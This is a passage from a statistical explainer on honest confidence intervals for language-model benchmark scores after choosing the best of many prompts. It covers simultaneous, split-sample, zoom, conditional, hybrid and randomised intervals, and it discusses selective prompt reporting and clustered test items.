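If the interval has to be valid under every selection rule, the extra width is unavoidable. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that intervals are valid under all selection rules if and only if they hold for all candidates at once. This is because "all selection rules" includes the rule of reporting a candidate whose interval misses its target whenever there is one. No developer could follow that rule, since the targets are unknown. A developer who always reports the top score needs less protection, and methods built for that one rule can give narrower intervals.

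The protection covers only the prompts on the list. If a developer tries 20 prompts, drops the worst 15 and computes the critical value from the remaining five, the result is too small. With a correlation of 0.8 between prompts, it is about 2.37 instead of 2.65. The same mistake is common in comparisons between models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for analysing benchmark results, therefore corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the user does not plan to report. For nine published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions, it corrected for 36 comparisons instead of just the eight between neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not statistically significant.

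### The older theory is enough

Most of Kang's proof deals with difficulties that a prompt sweep doesn't have, such as regressions that gain terms as the sample grows. A prompt's score is the average of its item scores, which in Kang's terms is a regression of those scores on a single constant. For 20 prompts, the ordinary central limit theorem is enough, because the 20 errors become jointly normal as the number of items increases.

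Some sweeps are much longer, like the one by Mizrahi and colleagues with thousands of paraphrases. For these, *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) proves that the largest of p averages behaves like the largest of p correlated normal variables, even when p is far greater than the number of items n, and whatever the correlations. For bounded scores, such as right or wrong, this holds if (log p)⁷/n shrinks to zero fast enough. A later review, *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2022), gives a weaker condition, that (log pn)⁵/n shrinks to zero.

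These results are about limits and guarantee little for a benchmark of ordinary size. With 20 prompts and 500 items, (log pn)⁵/n is about 133. The error bound in the review is the fourth root of that, 3.4, times an unspecified constant. Unless the constant is small, the bound is greater than 1 and so uninformative, since an error in a probability can't exceed 1. Evidence that the method works at 500 items therefore has to come from simulation.

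Some of that evidence already exists, because researchers have applied the same idea to trained classifiers. In *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, Rink and Brannath (2022) considered a researcher who scores several classifiers on the same held-out items and then chooses which one to report. Following Berk and colleagues, they resampled the items, found the most extreme result among the classifiers in each resample, and used the distribution of those extremes to set a lower confidence bound for the chosen classifier. In simulations that tested accuracy on 50 or 100 held-out items, the bounds reliably reached their nominal coverage. A language model with a fixed prompt is also a classifier when the items are multiple-choice questions, so the method applies to a choice among prompts without modification.

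A developer with a fixed list of prompts could therefore do everything without Kang's theorem. The theorem is useful here mainly because it distinguishes an interval for a candidate's own target from an interval for the common quantity underlying all the candidates. Someone who uses the critical value but forgets this distinction will mistake a statement about 20 prompts for a statement about the model's ability.

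### The calculation for a table of scores

The calculation starts from a table with one row per item and one column per prompt. The entry Y(i, j) is the score of prompt j on item i, or the average score if the model attempted the item several times. The rows must be independent draws from the population of items. Scores within a row may be correlated in any way. Xu and colleagues make the same assumption about the scores of models on a leaderboard.

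1. For each prompt, compute the mean score M(j) and the standard error SE(j), which is the standard deviation of the column divided by √n.
2. Subtract M(j) from every entry in column j. Call the results D(i, j).
3. Draw one standard normal number e(i) for each item, and multiply the whole of row i by it. For each prompt, compute T(j) = [e(1)·D(1, j) + … + e(n)·D(n, j)] / (n·SE(j)).
4. Record the largest absolute value of T(j) among the prompts.
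5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below is the critical value, c.
6. Give every prompt the interval M(j) ± c·SE(j).

Each item gets a single multiplier, shared by all the prompts. A hard item lowers most prompts' scores together, and multiplying its whole row by one number preserves this correlation. With the data fixed, the simulated T(j) are normal variables with exactly the correlations found in the table, so this is the same simulation as Kang's with a different source of correlations. A separate multiplier for every cell would treat the prompts' errors as independent and make the intervals too wide. Zhang and colleagues do the same for tuned language models, using one multiplier per item across all the systems and tuning budgets they compare.

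None of this requires running the model again. For 20 prompts and 500 items, 10,000 repetitions take 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop does in seconds. Rink and Brannath's version also works for benchmarks whose score isn't an average, such as a correlation with human ratings, as long as the score can be computed with unequal item weights.

### The twenty equal prompts with the adjustment

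For the earlier example of 20 prompts that each have a population score of 70%, the adjusted intervals are as follows.

| Interval | Multiplier | Points either side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 4.0 |
| Sup-t, correlation 0.8 | 2.65 | 5.4 |
| Sup-t, correlation 0.5 | 2.91 | 6.0 |
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 3.02 | 6.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, allowing for the search makes the interval 35% wider. An ordinary interval would be that wide with only 274 items, so the search reduces precision about as much as removing 45% of the benchmark. The simulated interval is 0.8 points narrower on each side than the Bonferroni interval, and this difference shrinks as the prompts become less alike. At the correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 implied by the flips on the small legal benchmark, the multiplier is about 3 and the two intervals are almost the same width.

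The wider interval is still centred on an inflated score. At a correlation of 0.8, the winner scores 71.7% on average against a true 70%, so its sup-t interval runs on average from 66.3% to 77.1%. With independent errors, the winner averages 73.8% and the interval reaches 80%, although no prompt on the list is better than 70%. Xu and colleagues correct the centre separately by subtracting their estimate of the inflation. On 14 leaderboard benchmarks, this lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points.

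The two-sided interval also allots half of its permitted error to the chance that the winner's score is far too low, which almost never happens. As a result, when the prompts are equal, the sup-t interval at a correlation of 0.8 covers the winner's population score about 97.5% of the time.

A developer who only wants to claim that a model scores at least a certain amount with the winning prompt can use a one-sided lower bound, which lies closer to the score than the lower end of a two-sided interval. Step 4 then records the largest T(j) with its sign instead of the largest absolute value, and the bound is the score minus the resulting multiplier times the standard error. At a correlation of 0.8 the multiplier is about 2.36, so the bound lies 4.8 points below the winner's score, at 66.9% on average. The ordinary one-sided bound uses 1.645 and averages 68.3%, but it exceeds the true 70% in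 about 19% of sweeps instead of 5%, and in 64% of sweeps if the errors are independent. As with Rink and Brannath's bound, if the adjusted bound for any prompt lies above a threshold, the developer can be 95% confident that at least one tested prompt has a population score above that threshold.

An evaluator who worries that a model may be too capable can use the highest of the 20 ordinary 95% upper limits, without adjustment, as an upper limit for the best prompt tried. The truly best prompt is unknown, but it was not selected using the data, so its score plus 1.645 standard errors is a valid 95% upper limit. The highest of the 20 limits is at least as high, so it is valid too. In the example it averages 75.1%. Like all these intervals, it applies only to the prompts on the list.

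### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

All these multipliers rely on the t-statistics being close to normal, which they often aren't for right-or-wrong scores on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 independent items, with the model's true accuracy spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer items. If the model gets every item right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%.

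A sweep makes this worse. The standard error comes from the same score as the estimate, and above 50% it shrinks as the score rises, so a prompt that wins by luck has both an inflated score and a standard error that is too small. If a prompt with a true accuracy of 90% gets 96 of 100 items right, its estimated standard error is 1.96 points, and its score is 3.06 standard errors above the true accuracy. A multiplier of 2.65 then puts the lower end of the interval at 90.8%, which is too high. Under the normal approximation, the probability of this error for a given prompt is 0.4%, but the exact binomial probability is 2.4%. With twenty such prompts and independent errors, at least one interval would be too high in about 38% of sweeps, and the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.02 would not prevent this. In the running example, with 500 items and a true score of 70%, the probability for a single prompt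 is about 0.6%, so the approximation is tolerable there.

For a single prompt, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every value p for which the observed score lies within 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) of p, so the standard error is computed from the hypothetical value rather than the lucky score. The sup-t multiplier c can replace 1.96. With c = 2.65, 96 right out of 100 gives an interval from 87.1% to 98.8%, and 100 out of 100 gives a lower end of 93.4%. This corrects the standard error, but c still comes from a normal approximation.

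On very small benchmarks, it is safer to avoid the approximation. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses exact binomial probabilities, and Rink and Brannath suggest it for perfect scores, where their own method fails. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition with 15 mathematics problems. If a model solves all 15 with a prompt chosen in advance, the exact 95% lower bound on its accuracy with that prompt is 82%. If the prompt was instead the best of 20, a Bonferroni correction lowers the bound to 67%.

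### Whether prompts really differ

How much the adjustment matters depends on whether the prompts have different population scores. The table of scores can help settle this because all the prompts share the same items, which makes the estimated differences between prompts more precise than the scores themselves. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 1.3 points. Even if all 20 prompts had equal population scores, the gap between the best and worst observed scores would average 3.4 points. Allowing for all 190 pairs, a developer would need a gap of about 4.6 points to conclude that any two prompts have different population scores.

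Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried different prompts and sampling temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much. The standard error of a score near 77% is 3 points, and four equally good settings with independent errors would spread over about 6 points on average. Noise alone could therefore explain the range, but 198 questions are too few to show that the settings are equal. A test that doesn't account for two settings sharing the same questions would need a gap of more than 8 points to detect a difference.

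Changes that affect how the model works on a problem have clearer effects. Aali and colleagues compared prompting methods with McNemar's test, which checks whether one method wins more of the items on which the two disagree than chance would allow. The average score over six models and seven benchmarks was 60.5% under the baseline and 61.4% with the same instruction in a different template. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 66.2%, and the two automatic searches for better prompts then raised it only to 66.3%. The gain from reasoning is real, but searching further after that added almost nothing on average, so the equal-prompts example is a fair guide to much of that search.

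But averages can hide large differences in single cases. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with a prompt returned by one of the automatic searches. With 1,000 questions, the intervals are about 3 points either side, so the 12-point drop is far too large to be noise. For software agents, the tools and instructions around the model matter even more. Epoch AI reports that switching this surrounding software alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

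Rewording a prompt can also have a real effect on scores. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts that asked a model to grade the quality of 2,780 journal articles, and measured the correlation between the model's grades and one expert's. Among prompts with equivalent meaning, the correlation ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.018, so 58 equally good prompts with independent errors would spread over only about 0.08. Using the same articles for every prompt should reduce that further. The observed spread of 0.10 is therefore probably not due to luck alone. The best wordings did not carry over to other models, and for a ChatGPT model the order was almost reversed.

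A model's answers can be very sensitive to the prompt even when its population score changes little. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right-or-wrong results into parts for item difficulty, the prompt, and run-to-run variation. Its main analysis leaves out run-to-run variation, so the share it assigns to prompts is an upper limit. That share also includes changes that cancel out in the overall score, like most of the flips on the legal benchmark, so a large prompt share doesn't prove that choosing a prompt will raise the score.

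How much of the winner's lead is real depends on the size of the real differences between prompts relative to the noise. Suppose the prompts' population scores have variance τ², the prompt-specific noise has variance σ², and both are normal. Then, on average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the typical prompt is real. In the running example, σ is 0.92 points at a correlation of 0.8, so 54% of the lead is real if the population scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and 91% if it is 3 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) checked a noise model of this kind on real prompts. A language model wrote four rewrites of an instruction at a time, and the researchers compared the best one's lead on the items used to select it with its lead on held-out items. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the winner's curse was about as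 large as the noise model implied.

### Prompt hacking

Some published comparisons appear to use favourable prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task, and the usual leaderboard reports the score from one instruction, which the model's developer may choose. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks and ran six embedding models with all of them. For most of the models, the reported scores tended to be above the median of the scores from these instructions, but on several tasks the reported scores of the BGE models were near the bottom.

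They call selectively reporting one favourable prompt "prompt hacking". It breaks no leaderboard rule and doesn't change the model. It need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. But it can change the ranking. When one of the BGE models used its best instruction for each task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth to third. When one party chose the best instructions for one model and the worst for all the others, any of the six models could come first.

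A score above the median is weak evidence of hacking by itself. A model may have seen the developer's instruction during training and do better with it, in which case the score is accurate for anyone who uses that instruction. The study also covers only small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters. Part of each reported advantage may be due to chance in which test items were used, and comparing the instruction with 40 others on the same items cannot separate that from a real advantage. The sup-t interval would account for this chance, but only the developer can compute it, because it requires the item-by-item results of every prompt tried, including those that never reached the leaderboard.

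## Narrower intervals for the winning setting

The sup-t method gives every prompt in a sweep a valid interval, but a developer usually publishes only the interval for the winning prompt. Suppose that 19 of 20 prompts score about 40% because they leave the answer format unclear, and the twentieth scores 70%. The twentieth would win in every repetition of the sweep, so chance doesn't affect the choice and the ordinary interval is correct. But the sup-t multiplier depends only on the correlations between prompts, so 19 prompts with much lower scores widen the interval as much as 19 with scores close to the winner's would. The Bonferroni multiplier of 3.02 makes the interval 54% wider than necessary.

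The interval can't be narrowed as much when the prompts are close in quality. With 20 equally good prompts and independent errors, it has to reach 2.80 standard errors below the winner's score to contain the true value 95% of the time, only slightly less than 3.02. The upper end could be much closer to the score, but the developer can't move it there without knowing that the prompts are equally good.

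### Choosing on half of the items

The simplest alternative is to split the items at random, choose the prompt on one half and score it on the other. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the prompt, the score on it is unbiased and the ordinary interval applies. The developer doesn't need to know the correlations or even how many prompts were tried.

In the running example, 250 items remain for scoring, so a 70% score has a standard error of 2.90 points and its interval extends 5.7 points either side. The sup-t interval extends 5.4 points at a correlation of 0.8 and the Bonferroni interval extends 6.2, but both are centred on an inflated score, unlike this one. Splitting also saves computation because only the winner has to run on the second half. With 20 prompts, this takes 5,250 runs instead of 10,000.

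The disadvantage is a noisier choice. If the developer chooses among the earlier prompts A, B and C on 250 items instead of 500, the best prompt, B, comes top in 55% of repetitions instead of 61%. C comes top in 37% and A in 8%. The winner's population score then averages 71.3% instead of 71.5%. The loss is small because the prompts most easily mistaken for the best are nearly as good. Choosing on 100 items and scoring on 400 would shorten the interval to 4.5 points either side but make the choice even noisier.

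Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, object that splitting also wastes information, because the winner's score on the first half is inflated but still informative about the population score. They derive intervals for the same chosen option that make some use of the first half and outperform ordinary splitting. With splitting, a developer may also publish an interval for one prompt and deploy another, if they deploy whichever prompt leads on all 500 items.

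### Ignoring prompts that could not have won

The zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian uses all the items both to choose the prompt and to compute its interval, and it adapts to how many prompts are competitive. A prompt whose population score is 20 points below the best one's can win only if its own error and the best prompt's error add up to at least 20 points. If each error is less than 10 points, the weaker prompt cannot win, so the correction does not need to protect against errors that small.

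The method turns this into a test of any proposed list of population scores. Let Δ(j) be the gap between prompt j's proposed score and the highest on the list. The test accepts the list if every observed score lies within max(r, Δ(j)/2) of its proposed value. The active radius r is the smallest value that keeps the probability of rejecting a true list at or below 5%. If all the proposed scores are equal, r is the radius of the simultaneous interval. If one is far above the rest, the allowances for the others are so wide that they almost never cause a true list to be rejected, and r shrinks to the ordinary radius.

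The confidence interval for the winner contains every value t that appears as the winner's score in some accepted list. Searching through all lists of 20 scores would be hopeless, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that one list per value of t is enough. This worst-case vector gives the winner the score t and places every other prompt as close to t as the data allow. If prompt j has observed score X(j), its place is

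min{(2/3)·X(j) + (1/3)·t, t}.

For a prompt that scored below t, this list puts the proposed score exactly Δ(j)/2 from the observed one, the largest distance the test allows. Small gaps make the active radius large, so if t fails with this list, it fails with every other list. The value t belongs in the interval if it lies within that radius of the winner's observed score.

When nothing is known about the correlations, the calculation reduces to one equation for each end. Let D(j) be the number of points by which prompt j trails the winner, and S(r) the probability that a single prompt's error exceeds r in either direction. The distance r from the winner's score to the lower end solves

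0.05 = sum over all prompts of S(max{r, (D(j) − r)/3}).

The upper end uses D(j) + r instead of D(j) − r. Suppose the standard error is 2 points, five of the 20 prompts are nearly tied at the top, and the other 15 trail by the same amount.

| The 15 weak prompts trail by | Distance to lower end | Distance to upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 points | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 30 points | 5.2 | 5.2 |

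The first row is the Bonferroni interval for 20 prompts, and the last row is almost the same as the Bonferroni interval for five prompts. If one prompt led all the others by 30 points, both distances would be 3.9, as in the ordinary interval.

The table also shows a weakness of the zoom interval in prompt sweeps. A prompt must trail the winner by more than four Bonferroni radii (24 points here) before the lower end of the interval moves, and by more than two (12 points) before the upper end does. Paraphrased prompts seldom differ that much, so with 500 items their zoom interval will usually be the same as the simultaneous interval. Zooming is more useful when some settings fail badly or the benchmark is large. With 14,000 items, the thresholds drop to about 4.7 and 2.3 points.

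Under a mild symmetry condition, the same interval also contains the highest population score among the settings tried, with 95% probability. The set of all settings that scored within twice the lower distance of the top score contains the best setting. Zrnic and Fithian applied this at the 90% level to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. By win rate, the simultaneous intervals left nine models that could have been the best, and the zoom correction left six. By Bradley–Terry score, the site's other measure of strength, the simultaneous intervals left two and the zoom correction left one.

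### Average coverage and conditional coverage

Splitting and zooming don't offer the same guarantee. Let W be the winner, which varies from one repetition of the sweep to the next. An interval has 95% average coverage if

P(the interval contains the population score of W) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability runs over all repetitions, whichever prompt wins. It has 95% conditional coverage if, for every prompt j that could win,

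P(the interval contains the population score of j, given that W = j) ≥ 0.95.

Conditional coverage implies average coverage, because the average runs over the possible winners, but average coverage doesn't imply conditional coverage. Suppose two prompts have population scores of 72% and 64%, with independent errors and standard errors of 2 points. The worse prompt wins about once in 430 sweeps. When it wins, its error tends to be so large that its sup-t interval, with a multiplier of 2.24, contains 64% only about 52% of the time. Average coverage is still above 97% because these wins are so rare. Andrews and colleagues show that as the gap between two options grows, conditional coverage after the worse one wins approaches zero.

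Neufeld and colleagues argue that conditional coverage should be the goal, because methods like Bonferroni are overconfident precisely when the choice was a bad one. They concede that this standard can be so strict that it allows almost no conclusions. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) base the choice between conditional and average coverage on the question being asked. A claim about drug A, made because A won the trial, needs conditional coverage, while a claim about whichever treatment wins may need only average coverage.

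By that standard, average coverage is enough for most capability reports. A statement that the best of 20 prompts gets a model past a threshold is about the model. Readers care how often such statements are wrong, and few care which paraphrase scored highest. A report that recommends a particular prompt for deployment needs conditional coverage, because its users will rely on that specific prompt. Splitting the items is the easiest way to get it.

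### Conditioning on the winner

An interval can also have conditional coverage without giving up any items. On the 500 items, C scored 74%, B 71% and A 67%. Given B's score, C could have won only by scoring above 71%. If the errors are independent and normal, C's score follows a normal curve with everything below 71% cut off. The interval contains every possible population score for which 74% falls in the middle 95% of that truncated curve. Statisticians call this the polyhedral method because the datasets in which a given candidate wins form a polyhedron.

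The result depends heavily on the winner's lead. The table gives 95% intervals for C with a standard error of 2 points, first for the actual scores and then for a hypothetical case in which B scored 73.5%. The hybrid row is for a method described below.

| Interval for C | Lead of 3 points | Lead of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1–77.9% | 70.1–77.9% |
| Sup-t, independent errors | 69.2–78.8% | 69.2–78.8% |
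| Conditional, independent errors | 68.3–77.9% | 44.4–77.1% |
| Hybrid, independent errors | 68.6–78.0% | 67.7–77.2% |
| Conditional, correlation 0.8 | 70.1–77.9% | 67.5–77.9% |

A lower end of 44% looks absurd, and it relies on the normal curve about 15 standard errors from its centre, where the curve is unreliable. But it shows how the method works. A prompt with a low population score that won by luck would probably score barely above the cut-off, and such a score gives little information about how low the population score is. When the lead is a small number d of standard errors, the lower end is about 3.7/d standard errors below the score, so halving the lead doubles the distance.

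Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the interval's expected length is infinite whenever the cut-off bounds the score on one side, as the runner-up's score does here. Most intervals can still be short, but leads close to zero produce intervals long enough, and occur often enough, to make the average infinite. The length exceeded in 1% of datasets is about ten times the length exceeded in 10%.

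The conditional interval is much shorter when the prompts are tested on the same items, because their scores are then correlated. If two prompts have equal standard errors and correlation ρ, then in the formulas of Andrews and colleagues the cut-off is below the winner's score by the lead divided by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.8, a half-point lead places the cut-off 2.5 points below the winner's score, and the conditional interval is 10.4 points long instead of 32.7.

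The same calculation also corrects the score. Andrews and colleagues estimate the population score as the value at which the observed score would be the median of the truncated curve. With independent errors, C's estimate is 73.8% if it leads by 3 points but 68.9% if it leads by half a point. In their data from an experiment on matching charitable donations, the corrected estimates of the best treatment's effect fell below the lower end of the ordinary interval.

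A near tie can also prevent the conditional method from confirming a result with strong evidence behind it. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a conditional test that succeeds only if the smallest p-value is less than α, the permitted error rate, times the second smallest. Suppose a developer wants to show that the winner exceeds a threshold, α is 5%, and the two best prompts have independent p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0002. The test fails because 0.0001 isn't below 0.05 × 0.0002, which is 0.00001. A Bonferroni correction over 20 prompts would succeed, because it requires only a p-value below 0.0025.

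The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues removes the extreme intervals. It first computes a simultaneous interval at a stricter level, such as 99.5%, then does the conditional calculation assuming that this interval contains the true value, so the final interval can never extend beyond the first. In the example with the half-point lead, the hybrid method raises the lower end from 44.4% to 67.7%. The conditional step uses a slightly stricter level than 95% to make up for the 0.5% chance that the assumption is false.

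The hybrid method gives up conditional coverage and guarantees only average coverage, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes. It does well when average coverage is enough. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues with 50 independent options, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval at every gap they tried between the first option and the rest. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), conditional intervals varied greatly in length, while hybrid intervals varied less but got longer as the number of candidates increased.

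Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method usually the most powerful when the scores are close to normal and their correlations are known. They didn't use it for leaderboards because the dependence between models' scores was hard to work out. A developer with the item-by-item results of a sweep can estimate the dependence between prompts' scores directly, so the hybrid interval is a good choice for a fixed list of prompts. It works less well when many of the candidates have little chance of winning, because its first step still covers them all. Zrnic and Fithian suggest using the zoom interval for that step, which should help in those cases.

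### Choosing the winner partly at random

Conditional intervals explode because the choice has a sharp edge: a prompt loses if it scores a hair below the runner-up and wins if it scores a hair above. Bakshi and colleagues remove the edge by choosing at random, with higher-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen. For a single winner, the probability of choosing prompt j is proportional to

exp(X(j)/(τ·s)),

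where X(j) is the observed score, s is the standard deviation of the observed scores across the prompts, and τ is a temperature. (They add a small constant to s so that it can't be zero.) This is a softmax rule. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the top score, and at a high one it chooses almost evenly. Dividing by s gives the temperature the same meaning on every benchmark.

The developer sets the temperature by choosing a regret budget, q. Regret is the top observed score minus the chosen prompt's observed score, in units of s. With p prompts, a temperature of q/log p keeps the expected regret at or below q. For 20 prompts and a budget of 1, the temperature is 1/log 20, or about 0.33. If the scores are spread like 20 typical draws from a normal distribution, the rule picks the top prompt about two thirds of the time, and the average regret is about a quarter of a standard deviation,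 well within the budget. With the 0.92-point spread of the equal prompts at a correlation of 0.8, the average regret is about 0.2 points.

Because the developer wrote the rule, the probability that it chooses a given prompt is known exactly for every possible dataset. The calculation multiplies the normal curve for the chosen prompt's score by this probability, instead of cutting the curve off at the runner-up. The interval again contains the population scores for which the observed score falls in the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. Its conditional coverage is exact if the scores are normal with known correlations, and approximate in large samples otherwise.

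Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated data, choosing the top three candidates with a regret budget of 1. All the methods reached 95% average coverage, and the zoom intervals mostly exceeded it. The randomised intervals were no longer than the zoom intervals, and about as long as those from an even split of the data, or shorter. Splitting had much higher regret. The polyhedral intervals were longer by the following amounts:

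| Simulated data | Candidates close | Candidates well separated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 453% longer | 99% longer |
| Right-or-wrong outcomes | 70% longer | 19% longer |
| Paired contests with draws | 102% longer | 30% longer |
| Importance of predictors | 254% longer | 134% longer |

In a separate example with normal data, the randomised, polyhedral and split intervals had the nominal conditional coverage, but the zoom intervals fell below it.

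The comparison with zooming is a little unfair, because the zoom intervals are built to contain all three winners' values at once, while each randomised interval has its own 95% guarantee. This difference disappears when there is only one winner. The randomised intervals' guarantee also assumes a single random draw, so it no longer holds if a developer dislikes the chosen prompt and draws again. Fixing the random seed before the sweep would let an auditor check that the developer drew only once.

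### When the winner's inflation helps

All these methods try to correct the winner's inflated score, but the inflation is useful in one common comparison. Suppose a developer picks the best of several settings, makes a planned change to it, such as further training or added worked examples, and then tests whether the changed version beats the winner. If the developer reuses the items from the sweep, only the changed version has to run, because the winner's answers are already on file. The winner's score on those items is probably too high, which makes the change look worse and a false claim of improvement less likely.

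Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, turn this into an exact guarantee using a one-sided version of McNemar's test. Let b be the number of repairs (items the winner got wrong and the update gets right) and c the number of regressions (items the winner got right and the update gets wrong). If the update makes no difference overall, each of these b + c items is equally likely to be a repair or a regression. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and the developer adopts the update if the p-value is 5% or less. The update passes with 30 repairs and 15 regressions (p = 1.8%) but fails with 27 and 18 (p = 12%).

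A regression is an item that the winner got right, which helped it win, while a repair is an item that it got wrong. Among sweeps that this candidate won, selection therefore makes regressions at least as common as in a fixed comparison, and repairs no more common. A useless or harmful update passes the test at most 5% of the time, whichever candidate won and however the candidates' answers are correlated. The test is exact, so it doesn't rely on a normal approximation, but it does require independent items and a winner chosen by the same right-or-wrong scoring.

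It also requires the developer to fix the update's recipe, data and random seed beforehand for every candidate that might win, without looking at the items used in the sweep. In Chen and Li's example of breaking this rule, two updates have no effect on average, and the developer tests whichever scores higher on the reused items. With 19 items, either update alone would pass 2.8% of the time, but the better-scoring one passes 5.3% of the time. That is only slightly over the limit, but the developer had just two updates to choose from. Rewriting a prompt after reading the winner's mistakes would break the rule more thoroughly.

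The inflation also makes real improvements harder to prove. In the studies by Chen and Li, the winners' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average. Some of the same luck also raised the updates' scores, so the measured gain was only 1.1 to 1.75 points too low. But reusing items provides more data. With 256 new model runs, a developer can compare the versions on 256 reused items but only 128 fresh ones, because each fresh item needs two runs. Under a simplified model, reusing items with that many runs is more likely to detect a real improvement than using fresh ones if the inflation lowers the measured gain by less than about 29% of the real gain.

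The evaluation covered 224 cohorts. Each consisted of a winner, chosen from several fine-tuned versions of a small open-weight model, and one update to that winner. The tasks were inflecting words and classifying bank customers' requests from the Banking77 dataset. In 112 of the cohorts, half of the updates used a recipe meant to help, and the others were designed to cause forgetting or overfitting. The other 112 were historical cohorts in which every update had improved accuracy on separate test data. The table compares, at equal budgets, a test that reuses the sweep's items and adds fresh ones when the budget allows with a well-calibrated test that uses only fresh items.

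| Cohorts | Test | Helpful updates accepted | Harmful recipes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Reused items | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Banking77 | Fresh items | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Inflection, mixed | Reused items | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Inflection, mixed | Fresh items | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Inflection, historical | Reused items | 99 of 112 | none tested |
| Inflection, historical | Fresh items | 86 of 112 | none tested |

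The one update accepted from a harmful recipe had in fact raised accuracy by 1.9 points. In the 112 mixed cohorts, reuse gave no clear advantage in accuracy, because the helpful updates gained 10 to 12 points on average, which both tests could detect. On the historical updates, accuracy was about 1 point higher with reuse, but that comparison was made after the fact. Reuse also let the developer stop sooner. An item the winner got right can't become a repair, so a bad update soon reaches a point where it couldn't be accepted even with the best possible results on the remaining items. On Banking77, stopping at that point, or once acceptance was certain, would have saved an average of 96 of 256 runs, compared with 48 for the fresh test.

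The protection works in one direction only. To show that a cheaper version of the winner is no worse, or that an update has done damage, the developer needs fresh items, because the winner's luck on the reused items would look like a decline in the new version.

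## Test items that are not independent

Every interval described so far uses the standard error of a score, and the usual formula for the standard error treats the items as independent draws. In the table of scores, each row is an item and each column is a prompt. Correlation between the columns is not a problem, because the sup-t method estimates it.

Kang's variance formula sums the squared residuals of the observations and has no terms for pairs of observations, so it ignores correlation between rows. If related items tend to be right or wrong together, the missing terms are positive and every standard error is too small. The critical value doesn't correct this, because it only multiplies the same standard error.

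### The design effect

Suppose n items come in clusters of m, such as ten questions about each passage of text. Each score has variance σ², two scores in the same cluster have correlation r, and different clusters are independent. The total score of one cluster then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

The first term comes from the m items and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items. With n/m clusters, the mean over all n items has variance

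(1/n²) × (n/m) × mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the items were independent, the variance of the mean score would be σ²/n. Correlation between items multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. This factor is called the design effect, a term that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

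Suppose the 500 items in the running example form 50 clusters of ten, with r = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the benchmark is only as precise as 263 independent items, and a score of 70% has a standard error of 2.82 points instead of 2.05. A developer who corrects for the search but overlooks the clusters multiplies 2.05 by 2.65, so the interval extends only 2.65/√1.9 = 1.92 true standard errors either side of the score. With 20 equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between them, coverage for the winner falls from 97.5% to about 88%. This is slightly below the 89% that the ordinary interval had with independent items, so the clusters remove all the coverage gained by correcting for the search. The ordinary interval's coverage falls to about 73% with the clusters.

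Much weaker clustering is enough to push the sup-t interval's coverage below 95%. This happens once the design effect passes about 1.26, which takes a correlation of only 0.03 between items in clusters of ten.

If clusters differ in size, the correct value for m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. The average cluster size is often close enough, but it can be far too low when a few clusters are large. Suppose 250 of the 500 items stand alone and the other 250 come from five passages with 50 questions each. The average cluster has about two items, which gives a design effect of 1.1, but the correct m is 25.5, which gives a design effect of 3.45.

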